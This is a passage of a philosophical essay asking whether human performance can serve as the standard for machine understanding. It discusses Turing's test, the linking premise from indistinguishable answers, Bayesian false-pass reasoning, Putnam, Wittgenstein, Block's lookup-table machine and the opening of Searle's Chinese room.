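# Human Performance as the Standard for Machine Understanding

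## Taking humans as the standard without defining understanding

Whether a machine can understand language is an old question in philosophy and artificial intelligence. It became a practical question with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and converse fluently. Some researchers think these programs understand what they read and write, others think they do not, and a few think they never could. They share no definition of "understanding" that would settle the disagreement.

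One proposal, here called the human standard, is to use people as the benchmark for understanding instead of defining it. Nearly everyone already agrees that people understand things. If a machine and people answer the same questions and nobody can tell the machine's answers from the people's, then the machine counts as understanding too.

### A dispute with no agreed terms

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of language-processing researchers. One question asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so no failure of an existing program could have settled it. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what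 "non-trivial" meant, so two researchers with the same beliefs about how these programs work could have answered differently.

The camps that Mitchell and Krakauer describe rely on different evidence. Researchers who grant understanding to language models mostly cite the quality of the models' conversation and their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with names like "general language understanding". Researchers who deny it argue that a language model has no body and no experience of the world, and that its training has taught it the form of language without the meaning. They note that it can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. On this view, people who see understanding in a chatbot are falling for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that some users came to believe understood them. Neither camp will persuade the other with its evidence, because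 they disagree about what understanding requires.

Models have improved greatly since 2022, but the disagreement remains. In 2025 the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and other psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, concluded that AI and machine learning have not converged on an account either. Philosophers often start from the commonsense thought that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, but they disagree on whether understanding requires consciousness. They also disagree on whether the ideas that make up an understanding have to be true, since physicists seem to learn a good deal from frictionless planes, which don't exist.

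The review sorts the candidate definitions by whether they concern a system's internal representations or its abilities. Either kind can also include a requirement about how the system acquired those representations or abilities, or about what, if anything, it feels. A chatbot could meet a definition based on ability and fail one that requires feeling, even if everyone agreed on the facts about the chatbot.

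### Why training on human text matters

A language model predicts which words are likely to come next. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Sean Trott starts with the simplest case, a program that only counts how often each word occurs in English. It predicts badly because it always rates "the", the most common word, as the most likely to come next, even though "the" hardly ever follows another "the". Its predictions improve if it takes the previous word into account, and improve further if it uses the previous two.

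Current models replace the counting with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts a hidden part of a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. This is repeated on text from large parts of the web and large collections of books. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

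People wrote most of that text, so training rewards a model for producing what a person would have written, and a model that works at all should give humanlike answers. Both camps cite this resemblance but interpret it differently. *Verbal parity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contains the optimistic reading that words in a language relate to each other much as things in the world do, so a good enough model of the words is implicitly a model of the things. The pessimistic reading is that the network has learned how people talk and nothing about what they talk about. Testers using the human standard assess only a machine's answers, so they don't have to choose between these readings first.

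### Turing's substitution

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, met the same difficulty with the word "think". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" and notes that an answer should begin with definitions. But if common usage determines what the words mean, then an opinion poll should settle the question. Turing thought that was absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

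In the first version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place, so the interrogator is in effect telling a machine from a human being. People now call this version the Turing test. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance but can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet and a chess problem.

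Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that average interrogators, given five minutes to ask questions, would tell the players apart correctly at most 70% of the time. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the prediction allowed for interrogators who could often tell the computer from the human.

Winning Turing's game counts in a machine's favour, but losing leaves open whether it can think. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Anyone who adopts the human standard on Turing's model should accept the same limit on what a machine's failure shows.

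Turing defended using typed answers as evidence of thinking in his reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing wrote that, taken to the extreme, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. A would go on believing that A thinks and B does not, while B believed the reverse. Instead of arguing the point forever, Turing wrote, people have adopted the "polite convention that everyone thinks". This convention makes conversation possible without proving that other people have minds, and Turing expected that most people who sided with Jefferson would sooner accept the game than give up the convention.

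The paper comes closest to addressing understanding in particular in its next passage. Turing observed that examiners already use the game without the second player. It is the viva voce, or oral examination, and its purpose is to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and a pleasant one, the machine says the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question depends on the last answer, so a recording of somebody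 reading a sonnet would be no use.

Turing said little more than this about understanding. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds the word in only two places in Turing's paper, the viva voce passage and a later remark about teaching a machine to understand and speak English. Rapaport also insists that Turing replaced the original question rather than answering it. On his reading, if a chatbot won the game, Turing would say only that it won, not that it thinks. This fits Turing's description of the original question as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Supporters of the human standard go further than Turing by keeping the old question, with "understand" in it, and treating the result of the comparison as the answer.

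### The proposal and its published relatives

Written out as a procedure, the human standard looks like this.

1. Count people as understanding the ordinary things they talk about, such as stories, sums and directions to the station.
2. Offer no definition of what they thereby have.
3. Put the same questions to people and to a machine, and compare the answers.
4. If the answers do not differ, conclude that the machine understands what the people understand.

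The first step takes over the job of a definition. A paint shop can match a customer's sample without any theory of colour, because the sample fixes what a match is, and here human beings are the sample. (Which human beings is a further question, since they differ a great deal from each other.)

The third step can mean either of two things. One is response matching, in which the machine's answers agree with people's answers to the same questions under a stated rule for what counts as agreement. The other is indistinguishability from a person's answers, in which no question reveals a difference, or no judge can detect one. A program could easily meet the first standard but not the second. It might choose the same options as most people on five hundred multiple-choice items, yet be recognizable as a machine within the first minute of conversation. The fourth step depends on a linking premise,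 that if the answers do not differ, the understanding does not differ either.

This bare form of the proposal is a reconstruction. Several published proposals come close to it, but each adds something or has a different purpose.

*Verbal parity* comes closest in its wording. It first defines a machine as having verbal parity when it can respond in writing to any written input as well as a human can. But as the post points out, only Tom Cruise can be expected to answer a question about what is in his pocket. The second definition requires the machine to do better than 95% of English speakers at any task presented in English. This avoids the problem, but it also changes the comparison from equalling people to beating nearly all of them at everything, which no single person does. Neither definition mentions understanding. The post offers verbal parity as a milestone for forecasters that is more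 concrete than "general intelligence" and on which a prediction market might take bets. For understanding, it requires an internal model whose parts relate to each other as things in the world do, in addition to good answers.

Trott calls the behavioural position the "duck test" view, after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. On this view, a model that behaves like something that understands language probably does understand it. He counts Turing's game as one of the oldest duck tests for machines and treats benchmarks as another kind. He notes that the saying seems to go back to a mechanical duck built by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, which quacked and appeared to excrete.

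He calls himself "more of a duck tester at heart" because he wants claims about understanding to be testable. But he also thinks progress requires a clearly defined concept of understanding, or more likely several, since there may be more than one kind and each would need its own tests. He therefore accepts the third step of the procedure but rejects the second.

The most prominent recent argument of this kind is about general intelligence rather than understanding. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they treat humans as paradigm examples and decline to look for a single definitive test. Instead, they weigh increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, from adequate conversation through olympiad medals to revolutionary discoveries, as people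 do when judging one another. They conclude that the leading language models already meet the first two of their three levels. Replacing "general intelligence" with "understanding" in their argument would produce something very close to the human standard, but they don't make this substitution. Another LessWrong post, *Meaning is use*, does address understanding, and argues from consistency that whatever counts as genuine understanding in humans should count in a language model too. Its argument relies on a formal definition of tacit knowledge, which the bare proposal does not use.

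Trott contrasts the duck test with what he calls "axiomatic rejection", the view that language models cannot understand because they lack something that understanding requires. His main example is a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which argues that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Trott argues that if researchers are certain beforehand that a model does not understand, its success on a comprehension test discredits the test, and they may have to discard tests that they still accept for people.

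Someone can require more than behaviour for understanding without holding this view. For example, understanding a story plausibly requires a mental picture of the situation it describes, and a researcher who believes this can still look for such a picture in a language model. The rejection of machine understanding is axiomatic only if no finding could overturn it.

### What recommends it

The first advantage is that research can proceed without agreement on what "understanding" means. A researcher who thinks that understanding needs a body and one who thinks that it needs only the right abilities can still agree on whether a judge told the machine from the person. They may draw different lessons from the result, but they will at least agree on what it was, which is more agreement than there was in the 2022 survey.

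Supporters can also say that using humans as the standard keeps the requirement from changing as machines improve. Chess was once treated as a test of thinking, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how it lost that role after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that when a machine acquires an ability that had seemed unique to people, people habitually downgrade that ability to something mechanical.

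Language tests have a similar history. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Researchers built a test out of such sentences because choosing correctly seemed to require knowledge of the world. Trott reports that language models then began to solve some of them. A sceptic who hasn't said clearly what understanding requires can ask for a new test each time this happens. Human performance is a more stable standard, since people's answers do not change because a machine has improved, but only if the testers choose the people and the rule of comparison before they see how the machine does.

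Another argument for the human standard is fairness. People assume that a neighbour understood the weather forecast without inspecting her brain. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says in the Harvard Gazette that, in human thinking, expressing a thought implies understanding it, so someone who says that it is raining presumably knows what rain is. She does not extend this assumption to ChatGPT, because she thinks that genuine understanding takes a kind of involvement in the world that ChatGPT lacks. A supporter of the human standard would reply that examiners and neighbours never check for that involvement, and that a requirement people apply only to machines needs a reason. This reply restates Turing's polite convention as a demand for equal treatment.

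Fairness is the strongest of the three. The other two are about convenience, and a quick, stable procedure can still give wrong verdicts. Fairness at least bears on whether the verdicts are right, because if good answers are enough to credit people with understanding, anyone who denies that they are enough for machines has to explain why.

### Competence and performance

How good the grounds are depends on a distinction that psychologists and linguists make between a person's underlying ability (competence) and what the person shows of it on one occasion under particular conditions (performance). A bookkeeper who has added columns of figures for twenty years might get three totals wrong at the end of a double shift, with a radio playing. Nobody would conclude that she cannot add, because tiredness and noise have spoiled her performance without changing her competence. Performance can also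 be better than competence. If she had copied every total from a colleague's sheet, the page would be perfect but would show next to nothing about whether she can add.

Using humans as the standard means comparing performance but drawing a conclusion about competence. Much AI testing has the same gap between evidence and conclusion. In Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Melanie Mitchell warns that outperforming people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as surpassing them at that ability. Chen, Grimm and colleagues add that researchers who report such scores often don't make clear whether they take good performance to be understanding or only evidence of it.

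For anyone who adopts the human standard, it matters whether performing well across enough questions is understanding or only evidence of it. If it is understanding, there is nothing further to find out once the answers match. If it is evidence, matching answers support a claim of understanding only to the extent that they rule out the machine's equivalent of the colleague's sheet. Someone can easily rule out the sheet for the bookkeeper by taking it away and giving her a new column.

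## The argument from indistinguishable answers to understanding

The reasoning behind the human standard is easier to assess as an argument with numbered premises.

1. Humans understand the ordinary things they talk about.
2. People know this about one another from their answers.
3. The machine's answers differ from theirs on no question.
4. Where answers do not differ, understanding does not differ.
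5. So the machine understands those things too.

The argument is valid. Premises 3 and 4 together imply that the machine does not differ from humans in understanding. Humans have understanding (premise 1), so the machine has it too. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject at least one premise.

The conclusion would still follow without premise 2, which brings in the argument from fairness to make premise 4 believable.

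Premise 3 goes far beyond what any test can establish, because a test can include only a limited number of questions. Even if no question anyone could ask would reveal a difference, the conclusion still depends on premise 4, the linking premise.

*Judge AI by Outputs, not Mechanism* (Miessler 2025) offers a popular version of this argument. Miessler concludes that a technology understands if it produces an output that a person would have needed understanding to produce. This works only if a machine needs whatever a person needs to do the same job. A person needs a grasp of arithmetic to multiply two four-digit numbers in her head, but few people would say that a pocket calculator grasps arithmetic because it gets the same answer. Miessler could reply that conversation is much harder to produce without understanding than the answer to a multiplication problem. That may be right, but it is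 a separate claim about conversation that would need its own defence.

Supporters of the linking premise could mean it as a definition of understanding, as a rule that undetectable differences are not real, or as a judgement about what best explains the answers.

### If the linking premise is a definition

One could define "understanding" as giving answers that do not differ from a human's. The linking premise would then be true, but the conclusion would only restate premise 3. The human standard was also meant to work without a definition of the word, and this approach supplies one. A researcher who thinks that understanding requires feeling will object that it defines something other than understanding.

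Turing saw no need to define thinking. In a 1952 BBC broadcast quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said that if he had to, he could probably say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

It is legitimate to adopt a definition of understanding openly, as Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) do in *Do Zombies Understand?*. One of their definitions is "functional understanding", which a model has of a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. Chess programs understand chess by this definition, and Goldstein and Stanovsky accept that result. The definition is clear and testable, but people arguing about whether machines understand may have meant something else.

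Researchers' treatment of one language task gives some reason to doubt that they mean functional understanding when they write about "understanding". In natural language inference, a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The paper that introduced SNLI, a well-known benchmark for this task, described the task as "fundamental to understanding natural language". Once programs' scores had little room left to improve, researchers built fewer models for SNLI and moved on to other tasks. If they had meant functional understanding, they could have announced that programs now understood the task. Perhaps they thought it was too small a part of language to matter much. But their behaviour also fits the idea that they never meant a high score by "understanding".

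### If undetectable differences are not real

Another defence of the linking premise is that if no question could ever reveal a difference between two speakers, it is empty to claim that one of them understands and the other doesn't.

This defence relies on verificationism, which the British philosopher A. J. Ayer made famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*, his principle holds that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if experience can verify it. Ayer applied the idea to machines fourteen years before Turing's paper. According to the biographical page *Alfred Jules Ayer* (2010), he proposed that the distinction between a conscious man and an unconscious machine is one between "different types of perceptible behaviour".

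Ayer had trouble stating the principle. The encyclopedia entry *Ayer, Alfred Jules (1910–1989)* reports that both his original version and his more elaborate one of 1946 allowed the kind of metaphysical statement he wanted to exclude. Critics also ask how the principle itself could be meaningful, since no experience seems to verify it. Its defenders can call it a definition of "meaningful", but people who use the word differently don't have to accept that definition.

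Even someone who accepts verificationism cannot derive the linking premise from it. Verificationism allows any observation to count, including observations of a machine's internal workings. Two programs that give identical answers might store different things, take different steps, or break down differently after damage. These differences are detectable, so verificationism gives no reason to dismiss them. To dismiss them, a supporter of the argument needs the narrower rule that a difference which doesn't show in the answers is not a difference in understanding. That rule is very nearly the linking premise, and verificationism doesn't support it.

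I suspect many people find the rule attractive because they worry about where rejecting it would lead.

If undetectable differences can be real, then a woman's sister might lack understanding without anyone ever finding out. The woman can admit this possibility and still have good reason to dismiss it as unlikely, because her sister has the same kind of brain and learned to talk in the same way. She does not need to claim that the possibility is meaningless.

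### If understanding is the best explanation of the answers

On one reading, the linking premise is that a machine that answers as people do probably does so because it understands as people do. People often infer causes this way. Someone who wakes up to wet streets, roofs and cars concludes that it rained, although a film crew with hoses could have produced the same scene.

Moor defended Turing's test as a source of inductive evidence of thinking, not as a definition of it. Later findings can outweigh such evidence. In an example from Moor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a machine passes the test, but it turns out that a person was operating it by remote control.

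According to the encyclopedia entry, the strength of the evidence depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human competitor are, and how many separate sessions there are. An unintelligent program could get through one conversation by luck, but enough long conversations with different experts can make lucky success as improbable as anyone likes.

On this reading, the linking premise contains a "probably", so the conclusion can only be probable, not certain. How probable it is depends partly on facts that can't be learned from the answers.

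Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows which facts those are. For a test of understanding, it comes to this:

odds of understanding after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate among those who understand ÷ pass rate among those who do not)

The last of these rates is the false-pass rate. All the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose 200 machines take the test and half of them understand, so the odds before the test are even. If 95% of the machines that understand pass and 2% of the others do, then 95 machines that understand and 2 that do not will pass. A machine that passes therefore has a 95 in 97 chance of understanding, or about 98%.

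Now suppose that 60% of the machines without understanding can pass. The test and the answers are the same as before, but 155 machines pass, and 60 of them understand nothing. A machine that passes now has about a 61% chance of understanding, not much better than the even odds at the start.

The starting probability matters too. A doubter who gives the machine a 10% chance of understanding should raise that to about 84% after it passes if the false-pass rate is 2%, but only to about 15% if the rate is 60%. Someone who starts at zero stays there whatever the machine does, a position Trott calls axiomatic rejection.

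More tests help only if they can catch machines that earlier tests missed. Suppose machines that don't understand have a 60% chance of passing each of ten tests, and that passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing another, either for machines that understand or for those that don't. A machine that passed all ten would have about a 99% chance of understanding. But if every machine that passes the first test also passes the other nine, the chance stays at 61%, where it was after the first test. Repeated testing therefore rules out luck, but not a reliable way of passing without understanding.

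### Why machines might pass more easily

A test's false-pass rate depends on who takes it. Designers usually check tests on people, and a test that proves reliable for them may be unreliable for machines, because machines can lack an ability in ways that people don't.

A vocabulary test is a fair guide to how well adults read, since people pick up most rare words by reading. A dictionary app could supply every definition on the test without being able to follow a paragraph. The test works for adults because hardly any of them have memorized a dictionary, whereas the app contains one.

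Language models might resemble the app in this respect. A person who doesn't understand a subject has rarely read every textbook, answer key and online argument about it, but a model's training text may include a large share of them. A low false-pass rate among people therefore doesn't establish a low rate among models, though this doesn't show that models lack understanding.

Stuart Armstrong argues in his 2013 post *The flawed Turing test* that the designers' aim also matters. He imagines a school inspector whom pupils impress with their answers about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. The inspector then learns that the head teacher had predicted the questions and that the school had taught nothing else for three years. The pupils do know these things, but their answers are no longer good evidence of an all-round education. Similarly, Armstrong would be much more impressed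 if a program designed to track rats across a city passed a Turing test than if one designed for the test did. He recommends varied tests that designers don't know about in advance.

Language models fall between these two programs, nearer to the one designed for the test. Their developers trained them to produce what a person would have written, which is a large part of what winning Turing's game requires, although winning it was not the developers' goal.

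The best reply came from a commenter on Armstrong's post, who said they knew of no way to fake human-level conversation perfectly without being intelligent. If no such way exists, a machine without understanding would almost never pass a sufficiently searching test, so passing would be strong evidence of understanding. The strength of the inference therefore depends largely on which alternatives are possible, such as the lookup-table machine, an imagined machine that finds a stored reply to the whole conversation so far.

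The false-pass rate among machines is hard to measure. Researchers would need a sample of machines that they already knew did not understand, and the human standard gives them no way of knowing this apart from the test itself. Nearly everyone agrees that Eliza, the 1960s chatbot, understood nothing, but researchers can infer very little from its results about how often a modern language model could pass without understanding.

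These considerations weaken the argument from fairness. A tester can apply the same rule to a neighbour and a machine and still reach different verdicts, because the false-pass rates may differ. The tester must still give a reason for thinking the rates differ, and the mere fact that one candidate is a machine is not enough.

### The comparison with water

Treating answers as evidence of understanding assumes that understanding is something beyond the answers themselves. The human standard identifies understanding by example, as whatever humans have. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam's work on the word "water" suggests that identifying something this way can make its surface signs, here the answers, less important.

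In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. The inhabitants drink it, wash in it and call it "water". Putnam argued that XYZ isn't water in the English sense, because English speakers use the word for the stuff in their own lakes and rivers, whatever that turns out to be. They used it this way long before modern chemistry, so an English traveller in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, with no way of finding out.

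The word "understanding" might work the same way. It could turn out to refer to a particular kind of brain process, a way of organizing information that computers could share, or something that involves consciousness. A machine that gives humanlike answers might then lack understanding, just as the glass of clear liquid may be a different substance even though it passes every test available in 1750. Supporters of the human standard are open to this objection because they refuse to define the word.

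Supporters of the argument can reply that not every word depends on a hidden nature, as "water" does. Two paints can be the same colour but contain different pigments, and a sundial and a quartz watch are both timepieces but share no mechanism. If "understanding" is like "colour" or "timepiece", its hidden nature is irrelevant. But people can ignore a timepiece's mechanism because they know what a timepiece is for, and a supporter who explained what understanding is for would have largely defined it.

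Appearances can still be evidence under this objection. Looks and taste were a good guide to water in 1750 because few other liquids in lakes look and taste like it, but they would be a poor guide in a chemist's storeroom. Similarly, how far to trust humanlike answers as evidence of understanding depends on what else could produce them.

### Public criteria for understanding

Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein would resist the comparison with water. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wrote that "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his exact meaning as unclear, but offers one interpretation, that we are justified in attributing a mental state only if facts about observable behaviour, perhaps combined with other facts, guarantee it. Behaviour would then be part of what the word "understanding" means, rather than only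 a symptom of understanding in the way that a rash is a symptom of measles.

Wittgenstein discussed a pupil who is learning to continue a series of numbers and suddenly says that he can go on. A formula may have occurred to him, or he may have felt relieved. Neither is understanding, since he could still write down the wrong numbers. His teacher judges by whether he continues the series correctly. People learn the word "understand" from situations like this one, in which everyone can see what is going on.

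A defender of the comparison with water can point out that people also learned the word "water" from what everyone could see. But suppose brain scans showed that two equally good pupils used completely different processes to continue the series. Most teachers would probably still say that both pupils understood it. By contrast, if chemists found that two lakes contained different compounds, Putnam would say that at most one of them held water. This suggests that "understanding" is less tied to a hidden nature than "water" is.

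But public criteria do not establish the linking premise, which requires that behaviour be enough on its own to guarantee understanding. On the encyclopedia's interpretation, behaviour may guarantee understanding only in combination with other facts. A teacher takes many such facts for granted, including that the pupil is human, hasn't seen the answers, and learned from a handful of examples.

Criteria for understanding can also fail when applied to people. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who repeatedly adds two, correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Nothing in his earlier answers had suggested that he misunderstood.

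Defenders of machine understanding cannot easily rely on Wittgenstein. Rapaport quotes his remark from 1934 that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. People developed the criteria for understanding in their dealings with each other, and they must still decide whether to extend those criteria to machines.

### What people come to call intelligent

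Rapaport thinks that whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He uses "Intelligent", with a capital "I", to cover thinking and understanding as well.

Rapaport points out that when Turing wrote about "computers" in 1936, he meant people who did calculations. By 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones, so the word had widened to include machines. The meaning of "understand" might widen too, without anyone discovering anything new about understanding.

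*The Turing Test* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this approach, called response-dependence, alongside the behaviourist and inductive interpretations of Turing's game. Rapaport compares the judge of a Turing test to the judge of a television cooking contest. A dish may lose because the judge hates the blue cheese in it, and the verdict also depends on the rival dishes. Judges of a machine likewise respond to its output, regardless of how the machine produced it.

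The judges Rapaport calls credulous have a friendly conversation with the machine and treat it as they would a person. Incredulous judges probe it hard for particular abilities, such as making its own plans, revising its beliefs and caring whether what it says is true. In January 2026 Rapaport concluded that language models satisfied the credulous judges but not the incredulous ones, though he warned that his list of missing abilities could soon be out of date.

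This view replaces the conclusion of the numbered argument with the claim that people will treat the machine as if it understood. Rapaport cares about this for practical reasons. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI-generated summary described Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he found out that the description combined two men with the same name.

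But the example also shows why people's reactions can't be the only test. Trusting the summary was a mistake because of what the system had failed to do, whatever readers thought of the system. The list that incredulous judges use is a partial account of what intelligence is, so asking which judges to believe raises again the question Rapaport wanted to set aside.

### Do zombies understand?

Goldstein and Stanovsky suspect that the two sides mean different things by "understanding", and they use a thought experiment to show this. They imagine a chatbot called Z that performs only mathematical operations on its input. Anyone can inspect its code, weights and training data. Z excels on every existing language benchmark and will excel on any future test, but it seems to have no experiences. It is the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a human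 but without consciousness. They ask whether Z understands.

People who say yes are using the functional definition, which requires only performance. People who say no, according to Goldstein and Stanovsky, mean "conscious understanding", which requires subjective experience as well as the same performance. For their research, the first group needs harder tests that expose subtler failures, while the second needs a way to detect consciousness, perhaps starting from neuroscientists' work on the brain activity that accompanies it.

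As evidence, they cite writers who connect the two ideas. Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet from emotions it felt. John Searle's Chinese room argument features a man who knows no Chinese but answers in it by following a rulebook. Searle later wrote that he had shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the capacity of thoughts to be about things).

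The diagnosis explains why a new benchmark record rarely changes a sceptic's mind, but it is probably too simple. Goldstein and Stanovsky say that only consciousness distinguishes zombies from humans. That is true of the philosopher's zombie, but Z is a computer program, and it differs from a human in body, history and internal processes. Somebody could point to how Z works as a reason to deny that it understands, without mentioning consciousness.

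They reply to this objection that if Z relied on accidental patterns in test questions, it would fail some question without those patterns. They add that if Z had memorized its answers, it would run out of them, because hardware is finite and language allows endless new sentences. These replies rule out two bad ways of producing good answers, but they don't show that every remaining way amounts to understanding, or that only consciousness could be missing.

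Some of their evidence can also be interpreted another way. They quote a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, which says that people find language coherent because they recognize each other's beliefs and intentions. A critic could require a machine to recognize beliefs and intentions without requiring it to feel anything.

Other people doubt that Z is conceivable, because they think nobody could perform so well without consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky count this as a version of the view that understanding requires consciousness. But it affects the numbered argument differently. If consciousness is necessary for answering every question well, a machine that did so would be conscious, and even the more demanding kind of understanding could be inferred from its answers.

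A new survey could check the diagnosis by asking the 2022 survey's question twice, once about functional understanding and once about conscious understanding. Comparing the answers would show how much of the near-even split came from researchers using "understanding" in different senses. If they still divided evenly over the functional version, their disagreement could not be mainly about consciousness.

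## Imagined machines that match humans without understanding

The linking premise allows no exceptions, so a single machine that gave answers indistinguishable from a person's but understood nothing would refute it. Philosophers have looked for such a machine in thought experiments, where it can be as large or as slow as they like. The two best-known candidates are John Searle's man with a rulebook (1980) and Ned Block's machine that looks up every reply in a store of recorded conversations (1981).

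### Block's lookup-table machine

The idea is older than Block's paper. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy raised it as a difficulty for Turing's definition of thinking. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, quotes their description of a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". They thought such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition but wouldn't fit the ordinary idea of thinking.

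Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* works out how the machine would operate. The paper is about intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all, but something without thought presumably understands nothing either.

Block first strengthened the view he wanted to attack. Human judges can be gullible, and they can underrate an intelligent machine because its style is odd. He therefore left out the judge and considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

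People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. To build the machine, a very large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible. To make these remarks convincing, the programmers imagine a particular speaker, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a keyboard to answer silly questions.

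The machine works only by searching recorded conversations. Suppose an interrogator types "Did you sleep well?" The machine finds all the conversations that begin with this question, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps a complaint about the dog next door. The interrogator asks what breed the dog is. The machine searches for conversations that begin with exactly those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. Because it matches the whole conversation so far, it won't deny ten minutes later that there is a dog. Another version stores less by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each thing the interrogator could say and one reply for each branch.

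If the programmers have done their job, the machine's answers are indistinguishable from a person's for up to an hour. The machine might still do badly at response matching, because it answers as Aunt Bertha would, and her answers need not match other people's.

Block says that the machine nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but a spectator who knows his method learns nothing about his ability from the games.

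Block rejects the idea that programmers deserve the credit for whatever any machine does. If programmers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. He adds in a footnote that a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent. So the problem is that the machine does so little to produce its replies, not that the replies are second-hand.

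Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, but not that the system must work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He considers his own machine unintelligent because its processing lacks a certain "richness", though he admits that he can't say much about what richness is. He doesn't think he has to, because people could see that a definition of life was wrong if it counted paper clips as alive, even if they had no better definition.

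Block disputes premise 4 of the numbered argument, the linking premise. He accepts that humans understand, and he designs the machine so that its answers don't distinguish it from a human. His example refutes the linking premise if the premise is meant as a definition, unless its supporters accept that the table understands. The example is a weaker objection to the claim that understanding is the best explanation of good answers, because that claim requires only that such machines be rare.

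The machine can converse for only an hour, but people have limits too. Block points out that no person could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic might answer that a person with unlimited memory and patience could go on forever, while the machine's table would run out. Block welcomes this answer because it compares the mechanisms inside the person and the machine, which he argues matter.

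Hanoch Ben-Yami instead argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, counts against it. A critic who agreed would look for questions that reveal the machine's reliance on a table. Questions about news would not do this, because Block lets the programmers imitate a castaway who has heard none for twenty-five years. A better question might be how long the conversation has lasted, because a table of typed sentences contains no clock. Block could reply by adding the time to the inputs. He argues that an intelligent being's senses could register the world in small discrete steps, so the possible sequences of sights and sounds in an hour are finite in number and programmers could list those as well. If so, a larger table would remove any difference in behaviour that a critic found.

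### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers know he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give such answers too, because they contained general information about restaurants. Searle wanted to refute the claim that the programs literally understood the stories.

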